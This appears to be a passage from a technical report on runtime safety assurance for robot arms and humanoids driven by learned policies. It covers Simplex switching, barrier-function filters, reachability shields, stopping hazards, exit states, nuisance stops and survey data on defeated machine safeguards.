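When a safety controller stops an arm for crossing a workspace limit, the tool has already crossed it. Several control engineering methods aim to prevent this. Before the robot executes a command from the policy, software checks whether the robot could still stay within its limits afterwards, and intervenes if it could not.

The methods differ in how they intervene. A certified monitor, such as an industrial arm's safety controller, stops the robot. A Simplex architecture hands control to a backup controller that engineers have already verified. A safety filter changes the policy's command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. If a tool is moving diagonally towards a plane that bounds the workspace, the monitor brakes the arm, while a Simplex backup might return the tool to a known safe position. A filter slows the motion towards the plane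 but lets the tool keep moving parallel to it.

A backup controller does not need to identify why the main controller failed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A backup system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In a robot, the learned policy is the main controller, as the pilot was in the F-16.

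### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup action, usually braking, can still keep the robot within its limits. Many states within those limits are not recoverable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash.

For a tool moving straight towards a limit, let $d$ be the remaining distance, $v$ the speed, $T$ the delay before braking starts and $a$ the braking deceleration. If the speed stays constant during the delay, braking suffices when

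$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.05 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the tool travels 0.05 metres before the brakes act and 0.10 metres while braking, so it needs 0.15 metres to stop.

A policy may also accelerate the tool during the delay. If its worst acceleration is $b$, the condition becomes

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}bT^2 + \frac{(v + bT)^2}{2a} \le d$$

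With $b$ at 5 metres per second squared, the tool reaches 1.25 metres per second before it brakes, and it needs 0.21 metres to stop, about 40 per cent more. The value of $b$ has to come from what the motors can deliver or from an acceleration limit the policy cannot change, not from the policy's past behaviour.

### How Simplex switches

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the three parts of the classic Simplex design. An advanced controller, here the learned policy, normally runs the robot. A baseline controller is the backup, and a decision module chooses between the two. Engineers have to verify only the baseline controller and the decision module.

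The decision module leaves the policy in control if every state the robot could reach before the next decision is within the limits, and every state it could reach at the next decision is recoverable. Otherwise it switches to the backup. Both checks are necessary because a robot could cross a limit between decisions and be back within it by the next one.

Designers often replace this calculation with a safety margin. In the example, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$ is the distance left over after braking. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, set the margin to the fastest rate at which such a quantity can fall, multiplied by the length of one time step, and switch when less than that remains. At 1 metre per second, the worst acceleration makes $h$ fall at 2 metres per second, so the margin for a 0.05-second step is 0.10 metres. The exact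 loss is 0.1125 metres because the tool keeps gaining speed during the step, so a designer who uses only the rate at the start of the step has to add a small allowance.

The policy can regain control once the robot has a larger margin, enough for several steps. Without this extra margin, control could switch between the policy and the backup many times a second. On an industrial arm, returning control to the policy must also follow the rules for restarting after a protective stop.

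The main drawback of Simplex is that the backup may take over too often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the policy can work only in the region where engineers have certified the backup controller. If that region is small, the decision module interrupts many motions that would have been safe. Their design enlarges the region by choosing among several backup controllers during operation. It kept a path-following mobile robot safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating demonstrations.

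### Black-Box Simplex

Some robots have no backup controller that engineers can verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking each backup plan just before the robot might need it. At every time step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner adds further commands that should bring the robot to a safe state and keep it there.
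3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence, allowing for disturbances.
4. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the module keeps the stored sequence.
5. The robot executes the first command in the stored sequence, and the module removes that command from storage.

If an arm moves at 1 metre per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and receives a command every 20 milliseconds, each braking command reduces its speed by 0.1 metres per second. A stored sequence could therefore contain one policy command, ten braking commands and a final command to hold still, which the robot repeats indefinitely. If the policy's next proposal fails the check, the robot starts executing the stored braking commands, which the module has already checked.

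The paper proves that the stored sequence is always safe, whatever the policy and planner propose, if the initial sequence is safe and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every proposal would meet this requirement, but the policy would never move the robot. The paper therefore also proves that the policy keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the planner always finds a safe sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

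In one case study, neural networks controlled 15 simulated F-16s as they crossed a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks acted alone, but with Black-Box Simplex, all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

The method requires more of the decision module, which needs an accurate model of the robot and has to finish its simulation within each time step. Predictions also become less accurate as the backup plan gets longer. This is a smaller problem for an arm that stops in a fifth of a second than for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

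### Control barrier functions

Most safety filters for arms use a control barrier function, a function $h(q)$ of the joint angles $q$ that is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. The distance from the tool to a workspace plane is a simple example. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) gives the condition for a robot that accepts joint velocities $v$ as commands:

$$\nabla h(q)^{\top} v \ge -\alpha\, h(q)$$

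The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and at the edge it may not move any farther out.

The filter finds the permitted velocity closest to the policy's velocity by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation with a squared quantity to minimise and, in this case, linear constraints:

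$$v_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v - v_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h_j(q)^{\top} v \ge -\alpha\, h_j(q) \ \text{ for every limit } j$$

Suppose the tool is 10 centimetres from a plane and $\alpha$ is 5 per second. It may approach the plane at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards the plane and 0.6 along it, a filter that works directly on the tool's velocity reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 unchanged.

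The constant $\alpha$ has to suit the arm's brakes or motors. A tool approaching at the highest permitted speed $v$ must decelerate at $\alpha v$. With $\alpha$ at 5 per second, a tool moving at 1 metre per second starts to slow 20 centimetres from the plane and must decelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. With $\alpha$ at 20 per second, it starts to slow only 5 centimetres away and must decelerate at up to 20 metres per second squared. If the arm can manage only 5 metres per second squared in this second case, the tool will cross the plane even if the filter solves every quadratic program correctly.

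The arm also has to follow the filtered velocity closely. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for errors in following commands. If the actual speed can exceed the commanded speed by 0.05 metres per second, such a filter could subtract that amount from the limit. In the example, the filter would then command the tool to stop its approach 1 centimetre from the plane.

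A filter for the whole arm can check only a finite number of points on the arm's surface. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) proves that checking points at a fixed spacing is enough if the software enlarges every obstacle by that spacing. Wilkinson and colleagues use this method in the VLA filter described earlier and also place points on whatever the gripper holds. In their simulations, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent when they left out the points on the held object.

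### Reachability shields

A reachability shield executes a motion only if a verified stopping trajectory follows it. Its software calculates the reachable set, which is everywhere the robot or a person could be during a given time. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop and a hand can move at up to 2 metres per second, the hand's reachable set extends 60 centimetres from its measured position, plus the measurement error.

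In the shield by Thumm and Althoff, the arm brakes along the path it was already following. Braking therefore cannot send it somewhere unexpected. The planner limits acceleration and jerk to gentle values in normal motion but uses the manufacturer's physical limits for a stop. The check passes if the space the arm could occupy, $\mathcal{O}^r$, never overlaps the space a person could occupy, $\mathcal{O}^h$, before the arm is at rest:

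$$\mathcal{O}^r(t) \cap \mathcal{O}^h(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } t \text{ until the arm stops}$$

The proof uses induction over time steps:

- **Start:** the arm is stationary, which counts as safe.
- **Assumption:** at step $k$, the arm has a verified trajectory that brings it to rest.
- **Check:** the software plans one more step of the policy's motion, followed by a new stopping trajectory.
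- **If the check passes:** the arm executes that step and has the new stopping trajectory ready at step $k+1$.
- **If it fails:** the arm follows the old stopping trajectory, and the rest of that trajectory is still safe at step $k+1$.

The arm therefore has a verified way to stop at every step, however long it runs and whatever the policy commands.

Thumm and colleagues extended the shield to allow gentle contact. Their software predicts whether the arm could clamp someone against a surface or between two of its links, and compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that type of contact. It can rule out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part. The arm can then move much faster. A study they cite found that critical skin injuries occurred at 5 to 20 times higher impact speeds when the body part was free to move.

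### When the assumptions fail

These proofs hold only under conditions that the software cannot guarantee by itself.

| Assumption | What happens when it fails | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| People move no faster than a set speed | Someone reaches the arm while it is still moving | Assume a higher speed and keep a larger distance |
| Sensing errors and delays stay within known bounds | The check passes for a place where the person no longer is | Treat old or missing data as an occupied area |
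| The model predicts the robot's motion accurately | The arm travels farther than predicted | Assume weaker brakes and test them regularly |
| The computation finishes on time | No newly checked command is ready | Execute a stored stopping trajectory |
| A safe command exists | The filter has no valid answer | Stop the robot and block the policy's command |

**Human speed.** Thumm and colleagues assume that no body part approaches the arm faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand reaching at 2 metres per second would travel 12 centimetres farther than their shield allows for. Their contact limits also assume that the person does not actively move into a harmful contact, for example by walking into the arm.

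**Sensing.** A policy can affect what the sensors detect, even if it cannot change their data. If it moves the arm in front of the only camera, the software may lose track of someone behind the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues also write that collisions can occur when a held object slips substantially in the gripper, because the software then protects the wrong space.

**Dynamics.** An undeclared load or worn brakes can make a recoverable state unrecoverable. In the one-dimensional example with constant speed during the delay, reducing the deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared increases the distance needed to stop from 15 to 17.5 centimetres. If the decision module allows only 15 centimetres, the tool crosses the limit by 2.5 centimetres.

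**Computation time.** Thumm and Althoff criticise an earlier filter based on a quadratic program because its guarantee holds only if the program is solved exactly and on time. Black-Box Simplex and their own shield can fall back on a stored stopping trajectory, so a late calculation only interrupts the task. But the software that executes the stored trajectory must keep running, so it should not share a computer with the policy.

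**Feasibility.** Suppose someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and is 20 centimetres away. With $\alpha$ at 5 per second, the filter allows the gap to close at no more than 1 metre per second, so the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second or faster. If a wall blocks its way, no command satisfies the constraint, and the filter needs a fixed response such as a stop. Agarwal's filter, described earlier, instead passes the policy's original command through, so it gives no protection when protection is most needed.

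### Filters that are themselves learned

A barrier function needs a formula for the limit, which is hard to write for an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a neural network to judge safety from camera images and a constraint in plain English. It estimates a value based on the equation

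$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. An exact $V$ would be negative whenever failure is unavoidable, so it would mark the boundary of the recoverable states. If the network estimates that the policy's action is too risky, the filter samples other actions and, among those the network rates as safe, chooses the one closest to the policy's.

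In 50 simulated scenes where the robot had to move a block without touching the named objects, the filter reduced the collision rate from 76 to 46 per cent. In a wiping task, the filter reduced it from 84 to 72 per cent. Collisions in the block task stayed at 46 per cent when the filter received exact object positions instead of images, so better cameras alone would probably not solve the problem, because the network does not reliably identify safe actions.

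In a separate test, Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards an object it was meant to avoid. In the block task, the arm hit the object in 26 per cent of runs when the filter had been trained on that object and 52 per cent when it had not. They write that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the constraint. The filter also uses π0.5's vision-language encoder, so the filter and a π0.5 policy would share that encoder's mistakes.

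They also tested whether eleven existing vision-language models could recognise a violation in an image. The most accurate model overall detected only 56.4 per cent of violations, and two models missed all of them. A learned filter may be useful as an extra layer for hazards that nobody has expressed as a formula, but it needs a safety controller as a backup, just as the policy does.

### From a proof to a safety function

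As with the gate, a proof covers the algorithm but not the computer that runs it. A verified filter is also meant to stay valid when a factory changes the policy. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation and argues that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions for it. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. On a robot arm, for example, the same filter code may be safe with a policy that keeps the camera's view clear and unsafe with one that doesn't.

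Most research filters run on computers without a safety rating, and some need a powerful GPU. Wilkinson and colleagues timed their filter on an RTX 4090 for a workspace 2.4 metres across. One complete calculation took an average of 6.5 milliseconds with a 3-centimetre map and 262 milliseconds with a 1-centimetre map. With a coarse map combined with a fine one around the task, it took an average of 8.5 milliseconds. These averages do not guarantee a maximum calculation time.

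To move such a filter onto a safety controller, engineers would have to meet the same conditions as for a safety-rated gate, and either replace camera data with data from rated sensors or certify the cameras and mapping software. The solver would need a fixed maximum running time and a defined response when it finds no solution. The robot would also have to carry out the filtered command reliably, so the motion controller and drives would become part of the safety function. A monitor that only stops the robot avoids this last requirement, because it can remove drive power if the arm does not slow down as expected.

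A more practical design leaves the optimisation on the unrated computer and has the safety controller check the result. Wilkinson and colleagues checked 679 points on the arm and its load, with two constraints per point and seven joint velocities. Once the coefficients are known, checking the result against these constraints takes about 9,500 multiplications. At their filter's rate of 150 cycles a second, a microcontroller can handle the required 1.4 million multiplications a second. The distances and directions used to calculate the coefficients would still have to come from rated sensors.

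Fixed workspace planes are easier to enforce because they need only the rated encoders. The safety controller could calculate the stopping distance assuming the worst possible acceleration, and begin stopping the arm while it can still stop before crossing the plane. An integrator could then place the plane close to the hazard, with a small allowance for measurement error, instead of moving it farther away to allow for overshoot.

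## When stopping is not safe

A stopped robot can still injure people. Stopping prevents the motors from doing further harm, but it leaves the arm, its load and its tool where they are. A raised casting can still fall, a heated tool can still burn someone, and closed brakes can keep an arm pressed against a hand. An independent safety controller therefore cannot protect people from every policy just by stopping the robot.

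### Clamped hands and raised loads

Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table and the force limit trips at 100 newtons. If the tool travels one more millimetre before it stops, the force rises to 175 newtons, at the hand stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre given earlier. The brakes then hold the tool there. After half a second, the higher limits for brief contacts no longer apply, and the motors cannot lift the tool off without drive power. Many arms have a manual brake release, but a rescuer who opens the brake of a loaded arm may let it sink further onto the hand.

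A raised load can fall even after the robot has stopped. According to *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, usually only the brake built into the motor holds a stationary vertical axis, and wear or oil can weaken it until the axis sinks or falls. Where people regularly work underneath, DGUV proposes redundant protection against falling that meets PL c with Category 3. It accepts a single brake, tested automatically at least every eight hours or once a shift, where people can only reach in briefly with their hands.

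The torque on a brake also depends on the arm's posture. The example arm from the stopping calculations has 20 kilograms of moving mass, a 10-kilogram payload and a reach of 1.3 metres. Stretched horizontally, it puts about 255 newton-metres on the shoulder brake. Folded to a third of its reach, it puts only about 85 newton-metres on the brake. A brake that has worn down to 200 newton-metres would therefore hold the folded arm for months, then slip the first time a policy stops with the arm extended. The brake test has to use the torque of the worst posture that the joint limits allow.

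### Grippers, tools and two-arm lifts

An emergency stop can make a gripper drop its load. On Universal Robots arms, it cuts power to the tool's electrical connection as well as to the joints, so a gripper that needs this power to keep squeezing may let go. A stop triggered by a scanner leaves the power on, so the same gripper can keep holding.

Hard braking can also pull a load out of a gripper that still has power. Suppose two jaws hold a five-kilogram part by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and both the part's weight and the braking force act along the jaw faces. Each jaw has to press with 55 newtons if the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and with 111 newtons if it brakes at 20. A gripper that presses with 80 newtons per jaw would hold the part in every routine stop but drop it in the hardest one.

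Removing drive power does not cool a soldering iron, and a grinding spindle with its own supply may keep turning. A stop can also make heat more dangerous. A hot-air gun that sweeps across a plastic part in two seconds does no damage, but it may start a fire if the arm stops while the gun is pointing at one spot.

When two arms carry a panel together, they have to stop in the same time and distance. If both move at half a metre per second, and one stops in 0.1 seconds while the other takes 0.2, the first travels 25 millimetres and the second 50. The difference stretches or squeezes the panel by 25 millimetres, and one gripper may lose it. An uncontrolled stop is worse because each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its path, according to *Glossaries*, a section of a robot manual on ManualsLib. A controlled stop keeps the arm on its path, but the two safety controllers still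 have to trigger it at the same time.

An ordinary program can lead an arm into every one of these states. A learned policy makes them harder to find in advance.

| Stopped state | How a programmed arm reaches it | What a learned policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Person clamped | The arm passes close to a table, a post or its own links at known points | The elbow takes different positions on different runs, which creates new gaps |
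| Load above someone | The path crosses a place where people work | The load may stop anywhere within reach, in a posture nobody has tested |
| Gripper loses its load | The power fails or the arm brakes hard | The policy may hold the object by an edge or far from its centre of mass |
| Hot or running tool | The stop comes while the tool is working | The tool may stop against a cable or a cardboard box |
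| Half-finished two-arm lift | One arm stops before the other | The grasps vary, so the tolerable mismatch is unknown |

### Robots that fall without power

A robot that balances on legs must keep its motors powered to stay upright. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules. That is about 350 times the 1.6 joules allowed by the contact limits in the chest example. A person underneath would absorb only part of that energy, but even 1 per cent of it would exceed the limit.

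Such a robot can fall whether its balance controller is conventional or learned. A learned policy also puts the robot in postures that engineers did not plan for, such as leaning far forward with a heavy box, and a tested kneeling routine may not work from them. If the policy also balances the robot, as in the humanoid study described earlier, the safety controller cannot cut it off unless a backup lowers the robot. Engineers have to verify that backup as part of the safety function.

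Lowering the robot also takes time. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel, a person walking towards it covers 3.2 metres in that time, and the robot could topple another 1.7 metres in their direction. A scanner would have to detect people almost 5 metres away, plus a margin for reaction time and measurement error. A frame or tether that catches the robot removes the need for most of this distance, but limits where the robot can walk.

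No finished ISO standard covers these robots. According to ISO's proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. ISO's separate draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots also excludes them.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, will cover robots with "actively controlled stability", which "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. The standard will not cover robots that a person steers continuously, or hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid. By June 2026, the project had reached stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on a committee draft. An enquiry draft and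 a final vote normally follow, so the requirements can still change. A second part, on integrating such robots into applications, is planned.

DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun on 2 March 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 in Germany and Europe. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that humanoid research has been slow to take up the key safety standards. Until ISO 25785-1 is published, manufacturers have to justify their own choice of safe state to customers and assessors.

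### Holding, releasing and retreating

For an arm with a fixed base, the simplest improvement is often a controlled stop that leaves the power on. The motors hold the load, the gripper keeps its supply, and the arm can still move away if it has trapped someone. This is a category 2 stop, so the safety controller has to keep monitoring the standstill.

Load-holding grippers use a spring or a self-locking screw to keep the jaws closed when power fails. This prevents dropped castings, but it can also trap a finger caught in the jaws, so the integrator needs to provide a way to open the gripper by hand.

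Motion limits can rule out some hazardous postures in advance. Joint limits can keep two links at least a hand's width apart, and workspace planes can keep the tool out of the space above a workbench. These limits suit a learned policy well because they require no information about the task, but they reduce the arm's reach.

If the arm has clamped someone, the controller can release the pressure by having the motors support only the weight of the arm and its declared payload, so the person can push the arm away. This depends on a correct payload setting, because an undeclared casting in the gripper would make the arm press down.

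The alternative is a retreat motion, in which the arm backs away by itself. Unlike a stop, which only has to remove energy, a retreat has to add energy in the right direction, and that depends on what the arm has trapped. Lifting the tool frees a hand beneath it, but if a hooked bracket has caught the person's sleeve, lifting pulls their arm upwards. The robot's elbow may also swing into someone standing behind it.

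In the clamping example, the tool has to back off by only 2.3 millimetres to take 175 newtons off the hand, ignoring flex in the arm. If the retreat goes the wrong way and the safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to stop it, the force on the hand rises by 188 newtons at 25 millimetres per second, but by only 38 newtons at 5 millimetres per second. At that slower speed, a retreat in the correct direction still frees the hand in about half a second. A slow, short retreat along the path the arm has just travelled is therefore a reasonable default, provided the force limit stays active throughout.

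If people rely on a robot's retreat for protection, the retreat is a safety function. The robot could fail to retreat when someone is trapped or retreat when nobody is, and the designer has to keep both failures rare. The trigger, the encoders and the drives all need a safety rating, and the GPU computer must not be able to start the motion or choose its direction.

Industry already uses protective motions in narrow cases. If a controller detects a brake fault on a vertical axis, DGUV recommends that the axis immediately move to a safe position, as far as it still can. If the axis is behind a locked door, DGUV recommends delaying the move until someone asks to enter. In both cases, the axis moves along a single line to a position known in advance. A robot whose policy handles arbitrary objects has no such known position, and its motion is not limited to one line.

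### Choosing an exit state for each phase

Gill-Lakhowal argues in *Physical AI Safety* (Automation World, 2 November 2026) that stopping a robot partway through a physical action can create new risks. He says engineers should therefore define and approve exit states, the conditions in which a robot should end up after it loses permission to continue. He also distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard, because a motion can be safe but unauthorised.

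The same phase of a task may need different exits depending on why the robot has to stop. This table gives plausible choices for an arm in a workshop:

| Phase | Permission withdrawn, nobody nearby | Person comes close |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Stop and hold | Stop and hold |
| Carrying a casting | Put it down in a prepared place, then stop | Stop and hold with power on |
| Heating a part | Lift the tool away, switch off the heat, then stop | Switch off the heat and stop; lift the tool only if the path is known to be clear |
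| Two-arm lift | Lower the load together, then stop | Stop both arms on their paths and hold |

Automation engineers already have some ways to define how equipment stops. Gill-Lakhowal lists PackML, a state model from the packaging industry, and ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, along with the positions that valves and similar devices take when power fails. He advises engineers to verify that these cover the robot's actions. The OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* explains that a PackML machine completes a set of steps before it counts as suspended. The machine then typically resumes without an operator once outside conditions return to normal. Resuming this way is suitable for a conveyor waiting for bottles, but not for a robot arm that may have trapped someone.

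A learned policy does not label the phases of its task, as a conventional program can. If another network inferred the phase and its output selected the exit, that network would become part of the safety function. An integrator can avoid this by identifying the phase from signals that do not depend on the policy, such as a rated switch in the gripper, the weight of the load at standstill and the power supply to the tool.

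Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. For a programmed task that takes 20 seconds, a tester could instead stop the arm at every tenth of a second and cover the whole cycle in 200 trials. A learned policy moves differently on each run, so the tester can't list every position to check. If 300 random stops all end safely, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such stops are hazardous. At that limit, a robot that stops ten times a day would still average one hazardous stop every ten days. Real stops tend to happen when someone reaches towards the arm, so the tester should concentrate trials on those moments.

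Gill-Lakhowal also wants engineers to document who approved each exit and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. The speed matters for action chunks because, if software withdraws permission only from the policy, the robot may finish the half second of motion it has already received. A tool moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 125 millimetres in that time, so the withdrawal has to act on the robot controller.

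### Stops when nobody is in danger

A nuisance stop is a protective stop that occurs when nobody is at risk. Universal Robots' *Protective Stop Service Note* (2020) treats an application with daily protective stops as wrongly designed and prohibits resetting those stops automatically. The rule applies to stops that follow a fault or collision detected by the robot controller, but Universal Robots allows automatic resumption after a stop triggered by a scanner.

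Several of the listed causes are likely with a learned policy. The payload setting may be wrong, the motion may change abruptly, or the arm may pass close to a singularity, a posture in which two joints line up and a small movement of the tool requires very fast joint motion. Developers can't edit a learned policy to avoid that posture, as they could by moving a waypoint in a conventional program, so they have to retrain it or add a gate that corrects its commands. Universal Robots' *Preventive Measures* gives another reason not to clear such stops automatically: nobody then notices the underlying fault, which can raise the risk of injury.

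A policy that works close to a limit can trigger frequent stops. Suppose the highest tool speed in each task follows a bell curve with an average of 230 millimetres per second and a standard deviation of 10, and the limit is 250. About 2.3 per cent of tasks will exceed the limit, or 33 stops a day at 60 tasks an hour. If the developer slows the policy so that the average falls to 215, the arm will stop about once every three days. Raising the limit to 265 instead would reduce the stops by the same amount without losing production time, so staff may prefer it.

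Frequent stops also wear the brakes if the arm responds with category 0 stops, in which the brakes work without the motors. At 33 stops a day, the brakes would have to stop the arm about 12,000 times a year. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* notes that brake wear varies with the number of such stops and recommends checking the stopping distance once a year. Stopping with the motor gives repeatable distances and preserves the brake for holding, according to ABB's *Robot stopping functions* (2022). DGUV points out that testing only whether a brake can hold a stationary arm will not reliably reveal longer stopping distances. An integrator with many nuisance stops should therefore measure the stopping distance more than once a year, because the scanner's position depends on it.

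### How often people defeat safeguards

The best survey evidence on bypassed safeguards comes from Germany. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (February 2024) reports the answers of 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, collected between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17.2 per cent. About a quarter knew of a resulting accident. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal.

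According to DGUV, an earlier German study, published in 2006 and based on about 1,000 experts, put the share at 37 per cent or more of stationary industrial machines. The apparent fall to 27 per cent may not be real, because the first study took place in metalworking companies (Otto, 2022, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*), while the second covered all industries. In the newer survey, the estimate for wood and metal companies alone was 39.6 per cent. Most of the machines with defeated safeguards in the first study were fairly new, so replacing old equipment would not have solved the problem.

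In the survey, 63.3 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as the tasks that most often lead people to defeat safeguards. An arm that stops 33 times a day creates many such occasions. Respondents whose superiors tolerated the practice estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 per cent among other respondents, and were twice as likely to report an accident. This is a correlation, and companies with careless managers may also have more accidents for other reasons.

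These figures are estimates by people who chose to answer, and they cover machines in general. The survey did not ask about software limits on robots. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent reported that people defeated movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9 per cent for light barriers and similar devices. That is mildly reassuring for collaborative arms, which rely more on such devices than on doors. However, anyone with the right password can raise a speed limit in a few seconds, and the change is less visible than a bridged door switch.

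Respondents rated intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery, the most effective remedy, with 72.4 per cent choosing them. Fewer false stops would reduce the temptation, but a camera that cancels stops reintroduces the problem of muting. If a policy runs close to its limits, the integrator can set the gate to cap the tool's speed below the safety limit and can compare the controller's safety checksum with the commissioning record after every burst of stops.

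## How learned policies behave when they are slowed, corrected or stopped

A stop or correction also changes what the policy does next, because the policy computes its next commands from the images and joint angles it receives after the intervention. Those inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. A conventional program that stops halfway to the tray can continue along the same path, because that path doesn't depend on a camera.

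### The feedback loop

Suppose the arm is carrying a bracket to the tray, and a safety filter pushes it 10 centimetres sideways to avoid someone's elbow. In every demonstration the arm went straight to the tray, so the policy receives a view not in its training data. Its next action chunk is less reliable and may lead back towards the elbow or towards another obstacle. The filter then intervenes again, which can take the arm further from the demonstrated path.

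A distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use. In this example, the safety filter causes the shift. If each intervention leads to another with probability $g$, one initial intervention grows into an average of

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

interventions. With $g$ at 0.2, that is 1.25. With $g$ at 0.9, it is 10, so a policy that would reach a limit six times an hour triggers 60 interventions instead.

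Small displacements can make a policy unreliable. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the arm's starting posture in ten simulated tasks and also moved the objects in most of them. π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0 per cent in the standard benchmark to 72.6 per cent. On a real arm, they tested a lunchbox-opening policy that had learned from 105 demonstrations with the same starting posture. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs from that posture, but in only 22.7 per cent when the start was off by 6.5 to 9 degrees. An error of 6.5 degrees in the base joint would move a tool 0.8 metres from that joint by about 9 centimetres, roughly as far as the filter moved the bracket.

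### Losing the task and losing safety

A policy that no longer finishes its task may still be safe. If the arm stops in a safe position with a bracket in its gripper, the factory loses only production time. An arm can also finish its task after passing much too close to someone, so developers need to measure safety and task success separately.

Fraunhofer IKS did this in the 10,000 simulated scenarios for Hitachi described earlier. The added safeguards raised safety but lowered availability. The project summary gives no percentages, so other companies cannot judge whether they would accept the same loss of productivity.

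A failed task can still lead to an injury in several ways:

- **Falling or misplaced objects:** after a correction, the policy may release the bracket beside the tray, where it may land on someone's foot.
- **More visits by people:** if success falls from 98 to 80 per cent at 60 tasks an hour, the number of failures that someone may have to clear up rises from about 1 to 12 an hour.
- **More demands on the safety functions:** an arm in unfamiliar states may reach its limits more often.
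- **Pressure to loosen limits:** staff who blame the filter for failed tasks may weaken it or switch it off.

### Braking along the intended path

The filter by Römer and colleagues plans a trajectory through each action chunk, then slows or stops the arm along that path instead of correcting it sideways. The arm therefore stays in positions that the policy generated, which are more likely to resemble the demonstrations.

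They compared this filter with a barrier-function filter, which can push the arm off its path, in three standard simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns while the arm worked. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the arm completed the task.

| Method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
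| No filter, direct control of the tool | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| No filter, same joint trajectories as the braking filter | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Braking along the path, no contact allowed | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| Braking along the path, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

Braking itself barely lowered the success rate, since the arm succeeded in 70 per cent of runs when it followed the same kind of trajectory without stopping. Most of the drop from 91 per cent probably came from small errors in converting tool movements into joint movements, which affected the nut task most.

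The paper gives the advantage over the barrier-function filter as 68 per cent in one place and 51 per cent in another. The 68 is the difference in percentage points between 72 and 4 per cent, but it compares a filter that allows gentle contact with one that forbids it. When both filters forbid contact, the difference is 65 points. The 51 matches the average of those 65 points and a 37-point difference on a real arm, although the paper attributes that figure to the simulations.

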